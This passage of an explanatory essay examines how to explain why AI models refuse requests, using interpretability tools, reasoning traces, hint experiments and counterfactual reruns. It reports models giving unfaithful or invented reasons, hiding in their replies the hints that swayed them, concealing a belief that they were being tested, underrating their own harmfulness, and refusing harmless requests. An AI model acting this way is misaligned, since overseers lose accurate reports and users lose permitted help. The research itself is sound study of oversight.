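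The researchers then amplified each direction in turn and gave the model 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate above 90%, both for prompts that called for a refusal and for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused. With the direction derived from questions about its body, the model stressed that it isn't human. With those derived from harmful requests, it made moral judgments or warned about the law.

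Amplifying a direction shows that it can produce a refusal, but not that it produced the refusals people actually see. Suppressing it is more informative. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction derived from safety refusals, those refusals mostly disappeared, but the model still declined about 30–50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. The safety direction therefore probably doesn't explain why a model declined an incomplete request. Joad and colleagues say that their interventions test whether the directions are relevant, but don't establish that refusals pass through them.

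Their categories also count some requests for clarification as non-compliance. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the comparison then groups refusing and asking together, as in the two-activation example.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing on principle

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in subject, in vocabulary and in whether the model refuses, so a direction may pick up all these differences. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reduced this problem by writing 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one template, someone asks how to find a phone number. One version could ask for the number of an invented person, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't give. Each of these prompts is paired with a nearly identical one that the model can properly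 answer.

This experiment applies Lipton's advice about comparison cases by pairing each refused prompt with a close counterpart that the models answered. Son and colleagues used three open models and a retrained version of each. They kept only the sets in which all six models refused both problem prompts and answered both counterparts.

Son and colleagues found that the direction for refusing out of ignorance and the direction for refusing on safety grounds had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79, depending on the model. That is higher than most of the figures from Joad and colleagues, but the results aren't directly comparable because Son and colleagues used matched prompts and reported the layer where the two directions were most similar.

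A classifier that had learned to tell safety refusals from their partners was also 80–86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but one trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated most sharply in the last few layers. To interpret those layers, Son and colleagues looked at which words each direction made more likely. The shared direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

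They conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. By Lewis's test, the initial commitment can't explain why a model refused from ignorance rather than on principle, because it would have been present either way, but the later specification might. The difference would matter to the clinic's manager, who would supply missing information in the first case and remove the diagnoses in the second.

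The later part might also affect only the wording. In an example from Son and colleagues, amplifying it changed the reason given in the model's reply. If a model settles on refusing before it settles on a reason, the reason it gives could be an afterthought. But the lopsided overlap was already present in the early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal exists well before the final layers. The filtering limits the result further, because it removed every prompt on which the models disagreed. Models might well disagree on a request to email reminders from a sheet of diagnoses.

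### Sparse autoencoders and back-up features

A direction measures only the contrast that researchers chose when they built it. Other tools start from the activations themselves and are designed to break them down or translate them.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to convert a set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Each number is the strength of one *feature*, and each feature has its own direction. The rebuilt activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Researchers label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and, often, asking a language model what those texts have in common.

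With this tool, Joad and colleagues found a small set of features common to all 11 kinds of non-compliance and many others specific to one or a few. The shared features help explain why such different directions had the same effect. But the labels for several of them varied by benchmark. They were about harm when the prompts came from one benchmark and about the model's limited abilities when the prompts came from another.

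In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used 861 harmful prompts to search two open models for small sets of features that, when suppressed, would turn a refusal into compliance. Across all the prompts, they found 2,538 such features in Gemma-2-2B and 110 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some had labels about harm or violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the texts used for labelling were unsuitable or that these features represent general grammar. Either way, telling a manager that her reminders failed because of a punctuation feature would not help her understand why.

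Some features in these sets, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had marked them as critical. Yet when Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the set, suppressing the rest led to compliance far less often. In Gemma, the number of prompts on which the model complied fell from roughly 280 to 103. Their explanation is that some features act as back-ups, becoming active only when others are suppressed.

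This resembles overdetermination, except that an inactive back-up feature, unlike the clinic's column and its rule against mass email, contributed nothing to the actual refusal. An engineer would still have to suppress it along with the active features to get compliance. So the features that caused a refusal can differ from the features an engineer must change to get the foil. An engineer who suppresses one feature and still sees a refusal may be wrong to conclude that the feature played no part in the original one.

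Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, objects to using sparse autoencoders at all. They became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for this and that most neurons can be understood directly. The essay is informal and presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers could study the model itself and avoid the error that a sparse autoencoder's approximation introduces, but they would still have to work out which neurons made the difference between refusing and asking.

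### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that experts still have to interpret the output of tools like sparse autoencoders. Two newer tools produce ordinary sentences.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, which it takes as input. They train it on cases where they already know the right answer, then use it where they don't. It is useful to an overseer because the question can include a foil, such as "Was the model considering asking the user about the diagnoses?" But because the oracle is itself a language model, it can produce a plausible answer that the activations don't support.

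A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a model's activations in words without being given a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a set of activations, and the other receives only the description and learns to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

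The description could still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, a description could help the second copy rebuild the activations while misleading a human reader. However, in three Claude models, they found that descriptions became more informative as training went on. Auditors examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they corroborated their case studies with other methods. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration on open models, warns users that the tool can give "unexpected or incorrect explanations".

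A true description of a model's activations may still have nothing to do with the refusal, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use in that decision. Natural-language autoencoders can pick up a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it. If such a tool reported that the clinic's model had registered the manager's job, the report could be correct even if her job had no influence on what the model did.

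### What Anthropic's researchers now expect from these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model works, by breaking the model into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers described a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

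Anthropic made the change partly because a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what the model is doing. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning trace was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A growing number of AI incidents need to be explained. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which contextual factors drove its decision. A tool that describes activations addresses the first question directly. Answering the second requires showing which factors made a difference to the decision, and a description alone can only suggest candidates.

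Lindsey is more hopeful about translating activations into text than about fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders all failed to improve results in one test, which is discussed below with reruns.

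A monitor and an explanation also need different kinds of reliability. A monitor that flags many harmless cases can still be useful if a person reviews them. An investigator explaining a single refusal relies on one description of the model's internal workings at that moment, and if that description is wrong, the explanation is wrong too.

### Does "the refusal direction was active" explain anything?

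The hay reaching ignition temperature is a real cause of the fire in Hesslow's barn, but it is also a cause of every other barn fire that starts in the hay. The owner wants to know what ignited the hay this time, which was a cigarette.

"The model refused because its refusal direction was active" leaves out why the direction was active. Researchers define the direction using prompts that call for refusals, so "active" means roughly that the model was in a state like those that lead to refusals. The statement is still informative, because it could be false and it describes something that happens before the first word of the reply.

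Kazei's experiments show that such a direction may add little to an explanation. Kazei asked small models factual questions and compared refusing with confidently making up an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the activations along a refusal direction made every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third became refusals, and the rest went on to answer. When Kazei left the activations alone and forced the model to begin with a refusal's opening words, about a third of the replies also became refusals. In this model, saying that the direction was active therefore means little more than that the model was about to start its reply like a refusal.

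The result comes from a very small model and from questions it couldn't answer, not requests it judged harmful. Gemma 2 2B behaved differently under a strong push, completing 87% of its refusals, though a gentler push lowered this to 30–40%.

When Kazei also pushed Qwen away from refusing, most of its refusals became made-up answers, while its correct answers stayed correct. The direction therefore helps explain why the model refused rather than guessed, but not why it refused rather than answering correctly, because removing the refusal didn't supply the missing knowledge. As with the image program that stopped answering "bee" but didn't answer "fly", the change removed the fact (the refusal) without producing the foil (a correct answer).

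The questions revealed at least as much about these refusals as the model's internal workings did. All 147 of Qwen's refusals came from questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Qwen also failed about two-thirds of the obscure questions about older events, but it never refused one of them. Since it lacked answers to many questions of both kinds, ignorance can't explain why it refused instead of guessing, but a recent date might.

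The date only partly explains when Qwen refuses, because Qwen also guessed wrongly on many recent questions. A classifier that used Qwen's activations was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly than the best classifier that used only information about the question. The gain was 16.3 points for Gemma and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama gain could be noise. It makes sense to run this comparison for any internal finding, because if the prompt predicts the refusal just as well, the activations may only reflect information already in the prompt.

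### Matching the model's own steps

Explanations based on internal evidence should be the most faithful, since that evidence comes from the process that produced the reply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it predicts the model's outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

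At the clinic, "it weighed the patients' privacy" and "the word in the heading set it off" both predict a refusal for this week's sheet. The privacy explanation is faithful only if the model represents something about the patients' details at an intermediate step and uses that representation to reach the refusal.

Experiments that alter a model's activations often show only how the change affects its behaviour. Kazei found three refusal directions in Qwen by different methods, at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another. Pushing activations along any of them turned most made-up answers into responses that opened with a refusal. This doesn't show which of the three directions, if any, the model uses without intervention.

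Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network's learned computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They acknowledge that this project depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have retreated from seeking full accounts of how models work. That doesn't refute the conjecture, because a method can be understandable and still take too long to work out, but it does mean that an overseer will usually have only fragments of the model's own steps, which are harder to test for explanatory faithfulness.

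### Which level of explanation?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. Here is how they might look for the clinic's refusal, with invented answers:

| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the computation for? | Keeping medical details out of bulk email |
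| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | The heading leads the model to represent the sheet as private, which makes a refusal opening likely |
| Implementation | How does the machine carry out those steps? | Billions of multiplications on particular chips |

For an open model, engineers already have the whole implementation-level answer. They know every number and can rerun every multiplication, but this does not help the manager at all.

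A foil only partly solves this problem. Suppose the model sends the reminders when the column is missing and refuses when it is present. The two runs will differ in very many activations, and many of those differences will help cause the different replies. Lipton's Difference Condition would let an engineer cite any of these causes. The contrast rules out what the two runs have in common, but it doesn't determine how finely to describe their differences.

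Woodward's idea of invariance helps in choosing between explanations. A list of 40,000 activation values applies only to this spreadsheet, and changing one patient's name would alter many of them. "The model treated the sheet as medical records" could also apply to next week's sheet and to one headed "Medication", so the manager can use it to predict what the model will do with them. If the explanation is false for "Medication", she could find that out with a test she understands.

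The explanation a person needs also depends on the decision they face, as van Fraassen's relevance relation allows. A developer choosing between ways to retrain the model needs an explanation at the algorithmic level, because the privacy and trigger-word accounts would require different training examples. A manager deciding whether to override the refusal needs to know what purpose it served. A statement about a direction belongs to the algorithmic level but covers only the last step of the algorithm.

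Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), proposes judging mechanistic explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that reliably indicate truth, and accepts that no list of them could be complete. Besides truth, an overseer needs an explanation that names the foil and bears on the decision. Those two properties don't make an explanation any truer, but a true explanation without them can lead her to choose the wrong remedy.

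### Internal findings against the six tests

The last column covers activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders. Features from sparse autoencoders do about as well as directions, but their labels add another source of error.

| Test | Refusal direction | Description of activations in words |
|---|---|---|
| Names the foil | Only the one built into the prompts, usually compliance | An oracle can answer a question that names one; a natural-language autoencoder takes no question |
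| Cites a difference-maker | Inside the model, sometimes; in the prompt, no | No, it suggests candidates |
| Is faithful | Uncertain, since quite different directions can have the same effect | Uncertain, and a true description may be irrelevant to the refusal |
| Holds over a stated range | Yes, for the kinds of prompt and the models tested | No, it describes one moment in one run |
| Bears on the decision | Sometimes for a developer, rarely for a manager | Yes, if it points to something she can change |
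| The overseer can check it | Only with access to the activations | Partly, by testing what it suggests |

The clinic's manager depends on the provider for findings about the model's internal workings, but she can still test those findings. If the provider reports that the model's activations represented a worry about patients' medical details, she could keep the heading "Diagnosis" and replace everything under it with appointment room numbers. If the model still refuses every time, that worry probably wasn't what stopped the reminders.

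## Can a model's own stated reasons be taken as the explanation?

Most overseers never see a model's activations. They read the reason the model gives when it refuses, or they ask it for one. This takes very little effort, and the answer is in ordinary words. But the answer may compare the refusal with a different alternative from the one the overseer is asking about, or have little to do with what produced the refusal.

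### What models write when they refuse

Li and colleagues gave 16 models the same 200 harmful requests, in 14 categories ranging from hate speech to self-harm. In 77% of cases, the model replied without providing anything the user had asked for. GPT-5.5 then sorted these refusals by the reason the model gave. On 77 refusals that people had also labelled, GPT-5.5 chose the same type of reason as they did 94% of the time.

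The table below gives the results, with invented replies from the clinic and the foils that each would address:

| Reason | Share of refusals | What the manager might read | Foil it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | Emailing diagnoses would breach patients' privacy | Full compliance |
| None | 23% | I can't help with that | None |
| Policy | 6% | My guidelines don't let me email health records | Full compliance |
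| Inability | 1% | I can't reach the mail account | Full compliance and partial help |

In nearly a quarter of the refusals, the model doesn't explain why it refused rather than doing something else. In most of the others, it explains only why it didn't comply fully, which is the easiest alternative to rule out. The least common kind of reason, lack of access, rules out the most alternatives, because a model that can't reach the mail account can't send anything.

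Older models generally gave reasons less often. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave none in 145 of its 157 refusals, while the much newer GPT-5.3 gave none in 16 of 175. Two Llama models from 2024 also mostly refused without giving a reason. Age isn't the whole explanation, though, since Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, left out a reason in 2 of 169 refusals.

The third layer of Li and colleagues' scheme records how the model words a refusal, for example whether it apologises, condemns the request or suggests something else. Apologies fell from 94% of GPT-4o's refusals to 4% of GPT-5.3's. In half of its refusals, GPT-5.3 recommended a better alternative to what the user had asked about. These replies often use the words "rather than" to compare two things the user could do, whereas an overseer wants to know why the model did one thing rather than another.

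All 200 requests were harmful, so an ethical reason was usually easy to find. The figures might differ considerably for a request such as a routine mailing with one sensitive column.

### What developers require

Anthropic's constitution, as described earlier, lets Claude keep its reasons for declining to itself as long as it is open about not helping. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a related rule. A model should say so when an instruction is beyond its abilities, then try to follow the remaining instructions. The rule doesn't mention giving a reason, and it allows exceptions to protect privileged information. OpenAI still calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), although it acknowledged in the 2025 text that the models in use don't yet fully follow it.

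The clinic's model could satisfy both companies' rules by replying that it can't email this file. The manager would then know she has to send the reminders some other way, which is useful, but she wouldn't know what to change.

This leeway is defensible because a model that explains itself may reveal a business's confidential instructions, and someone with bad intentions can learn from a precise reason which words to avoid next time. Still, an overseer can't count on getting a reason, and these rules do little to ensure that any reason she gets is the right one.

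### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by introducing a known possible influence on its answer. In a *hint experiment*, they add a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B with the hint and something else without it, the hint changed the answer, allowing for chance. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint.

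In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues in a prompt often swayed a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment on models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), these models mentioned relying on a cue less than 20% of the time.

Newer experiments compare the trace with the reply. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the trace and the reply for words connected with the hint:

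| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the replies would therefore have missed the hint in two-thirds of cases. The results varied by model and by kind of hint. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 replies, whereas Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned it in both. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the reply 59% of the time. When they followed an answer from a leaked or unauthorised source, they mentioned it only in the trace 63% of the time.

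Counting words probably overstates how often the traces acknowledge the hint. A trace that only repeats the word "professor" while restating the question counts as mentioning it. In some cases where the trace doesn't mention the hint, the hint may also have had no effect, because the model could have made the same mistake without it. Young cites companion work in which the choice of measuring method alone changed the results by up to 30 percentage points.

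Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They looked for a stated decision to act on the cue. Their cues concerned the user's outlook. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals that the user is liberal or conservative. Each cue either stated or implied the user's preference, and it appeared either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as an email chain. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm side without the cue.

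When an answer followed the cue, all 15 open models recorded the decision less often if the cue came through a tool or they had to infer it than if it came in a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Neither telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning nor instructing them to name the source of each piece of information reliably closed the gap. The instruction to name sources helped with seven models and made things worse with four.

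In the clinic case, the model reads the diagnosis column in a file it opens with a tool, and the file has no note saying that its contents are sensitive. If the pattern for users' preferences also holds for refusals, the trace is least likely to mention the cause in cases like this one.

Traces can also mislead when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites leading models that reasoned to "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. Training can change how often a model mentions what influenced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training substantially increased the number of mentions.

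A trace can omit the hint without containing anything false, because it may cite a real cause that would have favoured either answer, like Lewis's liking for places with plenty of trains.

### Which sentences in a trace matter?

Researchers use hint experiments to judge a response as a whole, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that this doesn't show what each step of the reasoning contributes. Researchers can measure this by *resampling*. They cut the trace just before a given sentence, have the model write the rest many times, and count the outcomes. Then they do the same with that sentence left in place. From the first set, they discard runs in which the new sentence means the same as the original.

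Suppose the clinic's model wrote "The staff don't want me to interrupt them" in its trace. With invented figures, 100 runs of each kind might come out like this:

| | Refuse | Ask | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Rewritten from that point | 48 | 43 | 9 |

Keeping the sentence raises the odds of refusing rather than asking from about 1:1 to 16:1. The odds of refusing rather than sending the reminders are 5.3:1 in both rows. So the sentence explains why the model refused rather than asked, but not why it refused rather than sent the reminders. Resampling a trace can thus answer a particular contrastive question, which reading the trace can't do.

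A sentence's position in the reasoning trace also affects how much it influences the answer. Young reports a 2026 finding by Ye and colleagues that reasoning has less and less effect on the answer after the first 70–85% of a trace. Boppana and colleagues used models' activations to show that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. A summary of reasons at the end of a trace may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

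Few overseers can do any of this with a commercial model. OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of the trace. It says that full traces may contain material that breaks its rules, and that competitors could benefit from seeing them.

### Before, during and after

A reason in the trace comes before the reply, so it can at least influence what the model does. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the traces of three open models. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an inserted sentence, the models included the expected name, here Einstein, more than 99% of the time. When the trace began with a sentence about avoiding Einstein, written as if by the model, the expected name appeared in only 7–44% of lists, depending on the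 model and the sentence.

A reason given in the reply usually comes too late to influence the decision to refuse. In the refusals that Li and colleagues studied, the model wrote something specific to the request before refusing in only 3% of cases. In most of the others, the words "I can't" came first. The explanation that follows can't have caused those words, although both may result from the same earlier computation. Son and colleagues similarly found that models seem to commit to refusing before they specify the grounds.

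When someone asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the model writes a new text about that answer. Hao and colleagues asked their models why they had left out Einstein, so the foil was clear. When the planted thought was outrageous, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, the models gave that kind of reason in only 1–18% of their answers. They gave milder planted thoughts, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, in 14–71%. Otherwise they offered unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields.

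These rates may be somewhat too low for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers appear to have asked the question in every run, including the many in which the model had listed the expected name after all. But the other two models rarely listed that name, and the smaller of them gave the planted reason least often of the three.

Asking a different model can also produce unreliable explanations. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had three language models explain the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation to demand. For each model, they picked 20 cases in which the program had moved in the wrong direction despite having a better option. The models wrote fluent justifications in 80–95% of these cases, partly because the prompt asked why the program had chosen the action and told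 them to leave out the mathematics. Raval and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits, although an overseer who asks "why did it do that?" also implies that there was a good reason.

### The case for stated reasons

Hint experiments look for failures, and a method can fail a contrived test but still be useful in ordinary conditions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that newer models fall for planted hints less often, so we learn less about them from these tests. The paper instead tests whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

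They gave 18 models short profiles and a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other language models then had to predict its answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two features. They did this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

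$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 30%, because they gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's explanations helped. The result held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations.

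To test whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by 2 to 4 points, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage is small, but it suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

Two of their results call for caution in applying this to refusals. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong. The scores also varied by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Refusals are probably more like the dilemmas than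 the diabetes cases, since 70% of the reasons in Li and colleagues' study were ethical.

Predicting well also shows only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, not the explanatory kind.

Models can sometimes describe their general tendencies too. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then retrained them to reverse the change. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a 0.79 correlation with their measured harmfulness. The ratings were least accurate after the corrective training, when smaller models rated themselves as much less harmful but their behaviour had improved far less, so an auditor who relied on the ratings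 would have stopped too early. A self-rating also describes a tendency across many requests, so it can't explain why a model refused one of them.

### When the model never refused

A model can't give the right reason for a refusal it didn't make. In Li and colleagues' study, when a filter blocked a request, the user received no text from the model. This happened to 9.5% of the requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to Grok 4.20, and to none of the requests to the open models.

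If the clinic's manager then asks the assistant why it refused, it may have no record of the block and so be unable to correct her assumption that it refused. None of these studies tested how models respond in this situation. But a model that readily explains why it left out Einstein could just as readily give a privacy objection it never had. She should find out whether a filter stepped in before she asks the model.

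### Stated reasons against the six tests

| Test | In the trace | In the reply | When asked later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the foil | Sometimes, if the trace weighs several options | Seldom; most reasons fit only full compliance | Yes, if the question does |
| Cites a difference-maker | Often, but less reliably when the cause is in a file | Less often than the trace | Unreliably |
| Is faithful | Partly, and resampling can test it | Uncertain, as the reason usually follows the refusal | Doubtful |
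| Holds over a stated range | No, though it helps predict similar cases | The same, but probably less for ethical reasons | Seldom tested |
| Bears on the decision | Yes, if it cites something the overseer can change | The same | The same |
| The overseer can check it | Only if the provider shows the trace | Yes, by changing what it cites and rerunning the model | The same |

The manager may do better to ask the model what change would have altered its answer than to ask for its reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose a small edit to their input that would change their own answer, and then tested the edits. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Researchers have also begun training models to predict the effects of such edits. At the clinic, the manager could ask, "What is the smallest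 change that would have made you send the reminders?" If the model replies that she should delete the diagnosis column, it has named the foil and proposed a difference-maker, which she can test immediately.

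## Does changing one thing and rerunning the model settle the question?

According to its reply to the manager, the clinic's model would have sent the reminders if the diagnosis column had not been there. She can test this by deleting the column and giving the model the same request again. Researchers call changing one thing in this way a *counterfactual edit*. Lewis, by contrast, could only reason about what he would have done if Monash had never invited him.

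One rerun shows little, because the reply depends partly on a random draw. Suppose she runs three versions of the request 30 times each, with these invented results:

| Version | Refuse | Ask | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the diagnosis column | 3 | 1 | 26 |
| Without the instruction not to interrupt staff | 5 | 24 | 1 |

Deleting the column cuts refusals from 27 to 3, and the model nearly always sends the reminders instead. The column is therefore a difference-maker for refusing rather than sending, but not for refusing rather than asking, because the model asks no more often without it. If she had counted only refusals, the two edits would have looked much alike, and she might have picked the wrong one.

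### What 30 runs can show

If a model refuses with probability $p$, the share of refusals in $n$ runs typically differs from $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 30 runs, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points when the true refusal rate is 90% and 9 points when it is 50%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 27 refusals in 30 runs fit a true rate of about 74–97%, and 3 refusals fit a rate of about 3–26%. These ranges are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall from 27 refusals to 3.

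Smaller changes in the refusal rate are harder to interpret. If a model refuses half the time and an edit has no effect, two batches of 30 runs will still differ by five or more refusals about a quarter of the time.

Even if ten runs produce no refusals, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%, which for a weekly mailing would mean a failure about once a month. The manager should also alternate between the two versions so that a model update can't affect only one of them.

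### Searching for the edit

The manager suspected the column because it was new. When nobody has a likely cause in mind, a program can search for one. CELL, a method that Luss and colleagues developed, does this without access to the model's internals. It splits the prompt into short strings of words, blanks one out and has a second model fill the gap with something else. It sends the edited prompt to the model under study and scores the new reply against the original. If the score is too low, the program tries other edits or further edits the most promising versions, until it succeeds or reaches its query limit.

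In symbols, CELL looks for an edited prompt $x$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)) \ge \delta$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $f$ counts the edits, $g$ is the score and $\delta$ is the threshold. In one example, a Llama model gave an informative answer about its job only after the word "worst" in the question had become "most important".

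The score determines the foil. Luss and colleagues tested one score that is high when the new reply contradicts the original. With that score, CELL found an edit for 58–79% of 500 prompts about moral questions, depending on the model and the length of the strings. But that score wouldn't help a manager who wants to know why the model refused instead of asking a question, because the reply "Sent" contradicts a refusal just as much as a question does. Her engineer would need a score that is high only when the new reply asks a question.

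Chance is a bigger problem in a search than in a single test, because a search tries many edits and CELL looks at only one reply for each. The clinic's model does not refuse in 10% of runs of the unchanged prompt. If the program tried 20 edits that had no effect, there would be an 88% chance that at least one appeared to work. An engineer who uses CELL should therefore rerun the winning edit many times before concluding that it works.

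### From one edit to an investigation

*Would this change your answer?*, which Adam Karvonen and three colleagues published in August 2026, automates the whole process. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
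2. *Screen.* Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and another model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. *Verify.* Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

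An investigation costs about $1–2. In the main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

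The agent's other experiments give a fuller picture:

| Version | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Both renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

The rest of the script evidently doesn't matter. Changing either name removes most of the errors, so the mistake depends mainly on the two names appearing together. The effect also appears, though more weakly, with "upper" and "lower", so the explanation covers names that suggest the limits of a range, not just two particular words.

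In this case, a response gets a "no" on the yes-or-no question whether it states the range correctly or never states it. A fall in the error rate could therefore mean that Gemma had stopped mentioning the range. According to the agent's report, Gemma got the range right about 97% of the time with neutral names, which rules this out.

Reruns can also expose a false reason in a reasoning trace. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected from picking two shows at random.

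### When either clue is enough

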